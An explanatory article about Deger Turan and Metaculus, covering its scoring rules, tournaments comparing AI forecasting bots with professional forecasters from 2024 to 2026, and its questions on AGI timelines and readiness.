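# Deger Turan, Metaculus and its tests of AI forecasting

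## Who Deger Turan is and how Metaculus works

Deger Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and build a record of how accurate they were. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public goals, and it must report each year on its progress towards them. The same year it won a $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy. By 2026 Metaculus had collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions, according to its page *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Under Turan it runs regular contests between AI forecasting programs and professional human forecasters.

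Each forecasting question on Metaculus comes with written rules for deciding the answer, which the site's general FAQ compares to a legal contract. Staff "resolve" the question by applying those rules. "Will Brent crude oil top $140 a barrel before May 2022?" is a suitable question, but "When will the United States collapse?" is not, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it had happened. Staff resolve a question as ambiguous if reports conflict about what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

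Metaculus resembles a prediction market. In a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In *Scaling Superforecasting*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Turan explained the difference with the case of a forecaster who agrees with the crowd. Suppose a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, and a trader also thinks the chance is 60%. Buying costs 60 cents and returns 60 cents on average, and selling is no better, so the trader stays out. Nobody learns that another person studied the question and also arrived at 60%. On Metaculus, the same person can enter 60%, and the forecast counts.

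Metaculus grants that its method has disadvantages as well as advantages, and would like to see more use of prediction markets. Forecasters on its site don't stake money, but the best of them win cash prizes in tournaments. Metaculus also hires some people with strong forecasting records to answer questions for clients as Pro Forecasters. Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that these clients have included federal agencies, hedge funds and large retailers.

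### Turan's route to forecasting

Around 2016, as a student at Stanford, Turan worked with the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky on a problem facing the US Federal Communications Commission. The commission had received about two million public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. His thesis was about how an agency should, legally and technically, take account of so much text. Many of the comments were copied form letters. Turan didn't think that made them illegitimate, since a person can read a campaign's letter, agree with it and send it on. That left the question of how much weight to give a form letter compared with a clumsy original comment or one from a bot.

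The tools were clustering and topic modelling, simple methods that group texts by the words they share, without anyone labelling examples first. Turan recalled in the interview that even this felt like a paradigm shift, because people had no idea what the texts contained. Turan has continued to make a related complaint about surveys that fix the possible answers in advance. If a survey asks residents whether to build a road from A to B or from A to C, they cannot answer that the town needs a bridge.

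Turan's next venture was a startup, Cerebra Technologies. It forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand across a population of 300 million for governments, hedge funds and international retailers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*. Turan therefore had some forecasting experience before 2024. Turan then became the first president and chief executive of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit lab that studies whether AI systems serve the goals of the people they affect. While there, Turan developed Talk to the City, a platform for improving communication between under-resourced communities and the officials who serve them. The platform addresses much the same problem as Turan's thesis, but with local officials instead of a federal agency.

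Most of this work concerned what people want, and Turan came to see a gap in it. An agency could know every citizen's wishes in detail and still not know which action would fulfil them. The residents of a city may all want fewer people sleeping on the streets, but a survey of their wishes can't show whether the next $5 million would do more if spent on housing or on lobbying. Forecasters at least ask what would happen if somebody took a given action, and they also combine many views, which was the part of the problem Turan already knew. Turan gave The Cognitive Revolution this reason for the move. The argument applies better to some forecasts than to others, because many Metaculus questions ask only what will happen. Turan also conceded in the interview that people find it hard to forecast what would happen under one policy or another.

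Metaculus announced on 18 April 2024 that Turan would succeed Gaia Dempsey as chief executive. According to Metaculus's announcement of Dempsey's own appointment, Dempsey had been an adviser to the platform and then the driving force behind its pandemic project. Turan came from outside Metaculus and did not immediately leave an earlier post as president of the AI Objectives Institute. Consistently Candid's podcast episode *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, recorded after the move, introduces Turan with both titles. The Foresight Institute's profile *Deger Turan* still named Turan as head of Metaculus in late November 2026.

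Turan made a first large decision within two months, announcing on 5 June 2024 that Metaculus would publish its source code in the third quarter of the year (Turan, 2024). Before taking the job, Turan had wondered why the code was closed. The staff had discussed opening it but worried about security, about how hard the code was to follow, and about forecasters finding loopholes to game the scores. A new scoring system had since run for some months without trouble, and Turan judged that the benefits now outweighed the risks. Researchers could test their own ways of combining forecasts, and nonprofits could run their own forecasting sites. Turan made one exception, for paid products aimed at businesses.

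Metaculus rewrote the site's code and announced its release on 7 October 2024, a week after the target date, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. In the replies to Turan's post, a developer of other open-source forecasting tools welcomed the decision but expected the code to be one large block that outsiders would find hard to deploy. The developer knew of nobody who had set up their own copy of his or her comparable web apps. Another reader knew several organisations that were looking for such a system. Turan had hoped for many small sites, each devoted to one goal, such as reducing microplastics. By 2026 Metaculus was offering private instances of the platform as one of its services, which sounds more like the commercial exception than the small sites Turan had hoped for.

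### How many forecasts become one

The number most visitors see is the community prediction, which combines the latest forecast from everyone who answered a question. For yes-or-no questions, it is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Turan called it a weighted mean in the 2024 interview, but Metaculus defines it as a median in its FAQ. For questions about a quantity or a date, forecasters draw a probability curve, and Metaculus blends the curves.

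Metaculus illustrates the yes-or-no case with three forecasters. On the first day, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is the median, 70%. On the second day, Cedar joins at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar had said 1%. The median is useful because one extreme forecast can't move it far. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving only 80% and 20%, and the median falls to 50%.

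Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones, and it leaves bots out of the figure by default. It also used to publish a more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, which probably made little difference to accuracy, given those scores.

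In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus reports that the plain version beat 99.5% of entrants in the 2023 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 97.7% the next year. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors shared by the whole crowd don't.

### How the scores work

Scoring probabilities is tricky because a simple rule can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose forecasters earned points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, and the question was whether a fair die would land on six. A forecaster who gave the true probability, about 17%, would earn 0.72 points on average, while one who said 5% would earn 0.80.

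A "proper" scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe. Metaculus builds all its scores on one such rule, the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome:

log score = ln(p)

The score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. On the die question, an answer of 17% now averages −0.45, while 5% averages −0.54 and 30% averages −0.51.

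A little calculus shows why honesty wins in general. Say a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is q but reports p. The score they expect is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q, and negative when p is above q. So the expected score peaks only when the forecast matches the forecaster's real belief. The score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong.

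Log scores can't tell a bad forecast from a hard question, and for that Metaculus uses the Peer score, introduced in late 2023:

Peer score = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(G))

Here p is again the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. Since a forecaster has no control over G, subtracting the G term doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected score, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

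If Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20% and the question resolves Yes that day, their Peer scores are +83.7, +40.5 and −124.2, which add up to zero, as Peer scores always do. Like Turan's trader, Bailey holds exactly the crowd's view of 60%, and would have had no reason to trade in a market. Under Peer scoring, Bailey gets 40.5 points if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No, so in this example Bailey can't lose points.

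Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that markets are zero-sum, but Peer scores are too. The more important difference seems to be that a trader has to beat the price, which already combines everyone's views, while a Metaculus forecaster only has to beat other individuals. The community prediction, which combines their forecasts, usually does beat them, and Metaculus puts its average Peer score at 14.8. Forecasters can therefore score well by copying it, which gives Metaculus a second reason to hide it at first.

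Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before their first forecast as zero, so forecasters with something to add benefit from starting early. A "spot" score uses only the forecast standing at one moment. In tournaments, each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only a few questions, squaring would tempt people to gamble, because a lucky high total pays disproportionately well, while a terrible total and a slightly negative one both earn nothing.

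The contests between bots and Pro Forecasters need a comparison between two sides, and for this Metaculus uses the head-to-head score. It is a spot Peer score with just one opponent. If the event happens, the bot's score is

100 × ln(bot's probability / Pro's probability)

and if it doesn't, the same formula applies to the probabilities that each side gave to No. Below zero means that the bot did worse. Say a bot puts an event at 70% and a Pro puts it at 80%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), about −13. If it doesn't, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), about +41. The bot gains more from a No than it loses from a Yes because the Pro had left only 20% for No, and the bot had left half as much again.

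The table below shows what the bot would get for reporting its estimate of 70% or something else, if that estimate is correct and the Pro stays at 80%.

| Bot reports | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −28.8 | +69.3 | +0.7 |
| 70% | −13.4 | +40.5 | +2.8 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +11.8 | −69.3 | −12.5 |

The bot scores best on average by submitting its actual estimate of 70%, even though it loses points seven times out of ten. If it matches the Pro's forecast, it neither loses nor earns points.

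If the Pro is right and the true chance is 80%, the honest bot loses an average of 2.6 points per question. That is small compared with the swing between −13 and +41 on any single question. Metaculus gives its Pros around 100 questions in each contest. Over 100 independent questions like this one, luck would typically move the bot's average by about 2 points in either direction, nearly as much as the Pro's real advantage.

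## The tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters

Turan had been chief executive for less than three months when Metaculus opened its first forecasting contest for AI, on 8 July 2024. Metaculus planned four quarterly tournaments with $30,000 in prizes each, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits to help entrants run their models. The entrants were bots, programs built on one or more language models that research a question and submit a forecast by themselves. Metaculus said beforehand that five to ten yes-or-no questions would appear each day and stay open for 24 hours, and that only the forecast standing when a question closed would count.

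Developers could improve their bots during a tournament, but the rules forbade them to intervene in individual answers. Metaculus trusted them to comply. Bots also had to publish their reasoning. They couldn't copy human forecasts from the site, because Metaculus showed no community prediction on these questions and its Pro Forecasters answered the same ones in a private tournament.

The events hadn't happened yet, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Leaked answers are a common problem in tests on old questions, where a model may remember the outcome or find it in a search result with the wrong date. Metaculus (2026) reviewed several papers that reported AI forecasts as good as those of top humans, and distrusted their results mainly for this reason.

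On 12 February 2026 Turan introduced the benchmark's new name, FutureEval, in a post on Metaculus. The main tournament now runs three times a year with $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller one called MiniBench offers $1,000 every two weeks, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). Metaculus also runs a leaderboard, for which it gives many AI models the same prompt and scores them on most of the site's open questions. The main tournament has become faster too. In spring 2026 a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and bots had 90 minutes to answer it.

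The early bots often contradicted themselves. Turan gave The Cognitive Revolution an example in which the forecasts for measles were a 75% chance of fewer than 200 cases, a 70% chance of more than 300, and a 65% chance of a number in between. These ranges cover every possibility, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 210%.

Metaculus measured this problem in the first tournament with sets of related questions. One question was whether all cryptocurrencies together would be worth more than $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024. Two others split that outcome into "more than $2 trillion" and "between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion". The probabilities of the two parts should add up to the probability of the whole. On average, the Pros' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.02 times their probability for the whole, while the combined forecasts of the best bots added up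 to 1.24 times. Most individual bots did considerably worse. The bots also gave events too high a probability. Of the events they put at about 29%, only 12% occurred.

### How Metaculus picks the two teams

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the tournament questions that the Pros don't answer (about 200 in spring 2026) and taking the ten with the highest total Peer scores. It compares this to a qualification tournament. If it ranked the bots on the questions the Pros answered, it would partly be choosing the ones that got lucky on those questions. The human team is the ten Pros, whom Metaculus chooses partly for explaining their forecasts clearly.

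Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one, using the same method as for the community prediction except that recent forecasts don't get more weight. On multiple-choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The head-to-head score compares the two combined forecasts.

In the first two tournaments, the size of the bot team could vary. Metaculus tried different sizes on the bot-only questions and kept the one that scored best, which was nine bots in the third quarter of 2024 and one bot in the fourth. From the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash, both at Metaculus, used a simpler rule, which they settled on before they knew the results.

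The Pros and the bots work under different conditions. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they could use slightly more recent news.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

The Pros have won all six comparisons, so every score in the table is negative, but the last two were very close.

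| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | 0.0014 (two-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
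| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 | – | 0.935 (two-sided) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and p-value. The interval beside them is calculated from that p-value, assuming the Pros answered about 100 questions, as they usually do.

On a question where the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 21% or 79% loses about 20 points on average to one who says 50%, which is roughly the gap in Q2 2025. The gap in spring 2026 corresponds to saying 42% or 58%.

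A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two teams were equally good. Two-sided tests count gaps in either direction, while one-sided tests count only gaps in the Pros' favour, which halves the p-value whenever the Pros are ahead. Metaculus has switched between the two. The spring figure of 0.247 is one-sided, and its two-sided equivalent, about 0.49, is the one to compare with the summer's 0.935.

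Neither figure shows that the bots have caught up, because with few enough questions even a large gap would not be statistically significant. The gap in Q4 2024 wasn't significant either, and a reader could have concluded that the bots were nearly level with the professionals, but the bots lost the next two contests by about twice as much.

The confidence interval for the spring contest runs from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. A forecaster would lose about 5 points by saying 35% or 65% when the true probability is 50%. The summer gap is smaller, but its interval is wider and includes a slightly larger Pro lead than the spring one does. Both intervals exclude a gap close to the 20 points of 2025.

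Luck on single questions explains much of the uncertainty. In Q4 2024, one question was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros knew it was worth $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The bot gave it 3%, based on an incorrect value of $1.2 trillion. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot's mistake gained it 124 points. Averaged over 96 questions, that is about 1.3 points per question, as much as the whole gap in spring 2026.

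Metaculus held a bot tournament in fall 2025 but didn't compare the bots with the Pros. Its May 2026 review counted four comparisons, the last in Q2 2025, and the spring results also treat that quarter's comparison as the previous one. Nearly all the measured improvement therefore came between mid-2025 and early 2026, and the scores can't show whether it was gradual or sudden.

The bots had probably been improving before that, even while their scores against the Pros got worse. Both 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. Wilson and Bash found that when Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions in Q1 2025, the bot team scored −37.5 on the multiple-choice questions and −9.8 on the yes-or-no ones. The Pros may also have improved with practice as a team. A bot that Metaculus kept running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with small changes, fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 within a year.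 Metaculus took this as evidence that the competition had become stronger, but considered it weak because ranks also depend on who enters and who drops out.

By spring 2026 the bot team was slightly ahead of the Pros on numeric questions, at +3.47, and behind on the other two types. Only 27 questions were numeric, so the lead could easily be chance. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of all questions that season, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did win.

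Individual bots have improved more slowly than the team. In both 2025 contests, all ten Pros finished above every bot. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in the summer, when they also held the first four.

### What made the bots better

In the 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Turan bet that a simple bot would finish near the top. Metaculus can test this well because it enters its own simple bots in every tournament. These bots search for news, give a language model a prompt of about 30 lines, repeat the forecast five times and combine the answers. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes.

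Metaculus's best in-house bot came 4th in Q3 2024, 6th in Q4, 1st in Q1 2025 and 2nd in Q2. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model matters more than the scaffold, which is the code that directs the model's searches, runs it several times and combines its forecasts.

But the in-house bots that came 1st and 2nd had an advantage unrelated to their simplicity. They ran on OpenAI's o1 and o3, which most other entrants avoided because of their cost. At least one developer's bot did much better than the in-house bot that used the same model. In Q1 2025, twsummerbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could decide which tools to use, came 8th, while the in-house GPT-4o bot came 44th of 45.

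Turan would lose the same bet today, although it was right at the time. By fall 2025 almost every developer had a top model, including 34 of the 39 who answered a survey, and Metaculus found that scaffolds now made a much larger difference. Its best in-house bot with the standard setup dropped to 14th, although a version with a more active search came 10th. In spring 2026 the best in-house bot came 18th of 173, the first time that none had made the top ten.

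Scaffolds may not fully explain the spring result. Metaculus leaves its in-house bots unchanged throughout each season, and the best of them ran on GPT-5.1. Other developers can switch models during the season, and nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the spring survey used the newer GPT-5.4. The fall evidence is clearer because it includes a comparison of bots running on the same model, GPT-5, with and without elaborate scaffolds.

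Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold helps a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. The top five scaffolded bots in fall 2025 beat their simple counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, and the best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the range is about 6 to 12 months. These figures probably overstate the benefit of scaffolds somewhat, since Metaculus picked the five most successful ones after the fact.

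Longer reasoning also seems to help. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered eight models twice, once with a standard setting and once with a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version beat the standard one for all eight models.

The evidence that doing more research helps bots is weaker. In the fall 2025 survey, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. In spring 2026 the correlation was only 0.19, and Metaculus couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.230). No search service has clearly outperformed the others over several seasons.

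Combining bots helps only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, according to Wilson. Many of the extra bots are weak, and they probably also share mistakes, since Metaculus's own bots made up more than a third of the spring field and nearly all used the same prompt.

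### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, having thought otherwise a year earlier. When the summer cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won the cup before.

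This doesn't contradict the Pros' narrow win over the same summer. The cup ranks individuals, and the median of ten good forecasters' predictions usually beats most of the ten. Luck also matters a lot with only fifty questions, and among hundreds of entrants somebody is bound to have a very good season. Percentages can also mislead, because most people answer only a few questions. An in-house bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

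Better evidence that AI has caught up comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the institute's trend line projected parity in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the result in July 2026, four months early. As with Metaculus, "parity" means that the test didn't detect a difference between the two groups.

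Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the AI systems may be relying on market prices. The institute itself had found that forecasts from one model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market's. A model that repeats the market price will look like an excellent forecaster, but copying prices can't help a client whose question has no market. Good Judgment also argues that many of the "market" questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that its clients mostly ask about new political situations and emerging risks.

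Both objections apply to Metaculus's tournaments to some extent. Metaculus hides its own crowd's forecasts from the bots, but it can't stop them from using Polymarket's. ManticAI, the startup behind one of the strongest bots, told Metaculus in 2025 that its system used "external forecasts" along with news and financial data. But the Pros can look up market prices too, so copying those prices wouldn't obviously give the bots an edge. Many tournament questions are also about published figures, such as Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol.

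Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros were ahead "by a large margin" as evidence against parity. That fairly described the four contests up to Q2 2025, the only ones with published results at the time. But on 2 September 2026 Metaculus published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

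## Metaculus questions on AGI dates and AI progress

The bot tournaments use questions that staff can settle within weeks or months. Metaculus's best-known AI questions cover much longer periods and are about when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do a very wide range of intellectual work. A user named Anthony opened the first of these, about "weakly general" AI, in January 2020. A harder question, about the first general AI system, followed in August.

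People disagree about what counts as AGI, so each question sets four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test (convince judges that it is human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
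| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from ordinary instructions |
| Do as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the exam | Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test covering 57 subjects |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |

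The weakly general system must also be able to explain how it works, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that one successful demonstration with the car is enough for the harder question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an older version of that question, which also required at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. The models of 2026 probably pass both written tests in the right-hand column, so the conversation and car tests remain.

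### How the dates have moved

In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. By 2023 it was January 2026, down from October 2042 only about a year earlier, according to The Decoder. January 2026 passed with the question still open, so the median was too early, though forecasters had given only even odds that weakly general AI would arrive by then.

The table shows later medians. The dates in brackets enclose the middle half of the forecast, so forecasters saw a 25% chance of a date before the first and a 25% chance of one after the second.

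| When forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | – |
| February 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) |
| March 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Sep 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | – |
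| July–October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
| December 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2030 |

About 1,800 people have answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was two years away in December 2024, 22 months away in July 2025, and two years away again in June 2026. A median that stays about two years away isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who sees a steady chance of about 3% each month will always have a median two years ahead, however long they have already waited. Forecasters may instead have kept underestimating how long the four tests would take. Later in 2026, the median date was almost ten months earlier than it had been in June.

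The date for the harder question has moved further but ended up close to where it started. It was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), then slipped by three years before returning to 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. The middle half of the forecast range narrowed from more than eleven years in February 2025 to about eight and a half by the second half of 2026.

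### The Turing-test objection

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Turan in 2024 that the criteria had seemed reasonable when AGI was distant but no longer matched what matters. Labenz thought AI had already passed the Turing test in the sense most people care about. Expert judges could still catch it, but mainly because its knowledge was too broad. They could ask ten very obscure questions, and no human could answer all ten. To pass, a model would have to answer "I don't know" far more often, which would make it less useful. If no company wants to build such a model, the question can stay open long after the important capability has arrived.

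Turan doubted that this was much of an obstacle, because a few language models checking each other could probably already behave that way. But that seems to support Labenz's case, because if passing is easy and nobody has made the effort, the forecast date depends partly on when someone does.

Turan also considered imitation a very low bar, and quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that people may lower their idea of a person until the imitation convinces them. Turan said people at the AI Objectives Institute used to joke that if you don't expect Jerusalem to be a united and peaceful city after AGI, your AGI may not be ambitious enough.

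Turan largely agreed with Labenz about the wording of the questions. Nobody in 2020 could have known which wording would be most informative years later, and Turan said the questions had "somewhat" served their purpose. They had probably made people take AI more seriously, though Turan said this effect is hard to track. Turan wanted to keep them and add better ones.

The Turing test may no longer be the main obstacle in the weakly general question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four tests because it was the only one with an opponent. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game. But these are three different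 models, and the question requires one system. If Mollick's count is roughly right, the most-watched date for weak AGI is now largely a forecast of when a general model will finish exploring a 1980s video game. Labenz's complaint therefore still applies, though he may have picked the wrong clause.

Relying on outside contests led Metaculus to resolve two earlier questions as ambiguous. In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018), 77 forecasters expected a best score of 88.7. The five people who answered *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* gave a median forecast of July 2031. The AGI questions reduce this risk by accepting tests similar to the ones they name, but Metaculus staff then have to judge which tests are similar enough.

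### Turan's proposal for an index

Turan proposed that Metaculus ask about 30 questions on slightly different aspects of AGI and combine the answers, much as a stock index combines share prices, rather than depend on one date. Turan thought even a loose collection of questions would be more informative than a single one. Linking them in a rigorous causal diagram might be better still, but Turan expected that to get complicated.

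Metaculus launched its first index in January 2025. The designer of an index gives each question a weight and decides whether a Yes would be good or bad news (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). The result is a number between −100 and 100.

Suppose the index has two questions. A Yes on the first would be good news, and forecasters give it a 70% chance. If a good outcome counts as +100 and a bad one as −100, the first question is worth 70 − 30 = 40 on average. A Yes on the second would be bad news, and forecasters give it a 40% chance, so that question is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If the first question has three times the weight of the second, the index is (3 × 40 + 20)/4 = 35. The index rises when forecasters become more optimistic about either question.

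The first index measures whether society will be ready for AGI. At a workshop in November 2024, participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They debated which questions to choose, and each had ten points to distribute. Eight questions remained, and two tied for first place: whether there would be laws on safety policies, outside audits and transparency, and whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents. Hickman hoped that readers would disagree with the weights.

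Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* differs from the index that Turan described. It takes AGI's arrival in 2030 as given and tracks how prepared people would be. Metaculus also lists a 21-question AI Diffusion Index on how quickly society will adopt AI, and a 40-question index on threats to US democracy. None of the three estimates when AGI will arrive, so the old date questions are still the only ones that do.

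An index also needs enough people to answer all its questions. Labenz said in the interview that a million questions would need about a billion predictions. Turan agreed that human attention was the real limit, and that 10,000 new questions a day would overwhelm the site. Attention can run short even with far fewer questions. One question from the AI Diffusion community, about how many business leaders will call their use of AI "mature" in 2029, had attracted three forecasters.

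### After AGI, benchmarks and *AI 2027*

In July 2024, Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI*, another set of questions, about what the world will look like five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is. Turan found it more interesting than the date questions because the answers show what forecasters think AGI is.

Metaculus forecasters seem to imagine AI that is powerful but does not transform everything. In the second half of 2026, their median forecast for world economic growth was 7.4% a year, which would make the economy about 43% larger after five years. They expected about 40% of the US population to be employed, and gave a 4.5% chance of mind uploading and a 1% chance of human extinction.

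There is less reason to trust these forecasts than most on the site. Only 35 people had answered the growth question and 28 the employment one. Forecasters may not get a score for decades, and they can assume different start dates for the five years. On the extinction question, forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting Yes, because none of them would be alive to receive the points.

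Two other sets of questions cover the nearer future. Metaculus announced the AI Benchmarks series in early 2024, according to EA Forum's *AI forecasting*, with questions about how well models would do on technical tests in 2025. In June 2025 it added a series that lets forecasters separately check claims in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and progress becomes extremely fast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published an update in November 2026 whose title again puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Forecasters on the general AI question have listed that update among the factors that could affect the date, but their median is still 2030.

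### How accurate the AI forecasts have been

Metaculus reviewed its record on AI after critics said its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". Three of its staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, looked at 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions that had resolved.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
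| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The second measure, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to quantities and dates. It is the average of the Brier scores for every possible question of the form "Will the answer be below x?"

The result on yes-or-no questions is better than chance but not impressive. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Metaculus pointed out that picking probabilities at random gives 0.33. The critics' figure of 0.237 came from only some of the questions. Still, the community prediction's score on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021 was only about half as high.

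A Brier score of 0.207 doesn't necessarily mean that people forecast AI badly. If an event's true probability is p, even a forecaster who knows p expects a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 30% chance. Good forecasters would therefore score near 0.207 on questions that are hard to predict. The reviewers suspected that AI questions are harder than most, but 64 questions were too few to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated. In their simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

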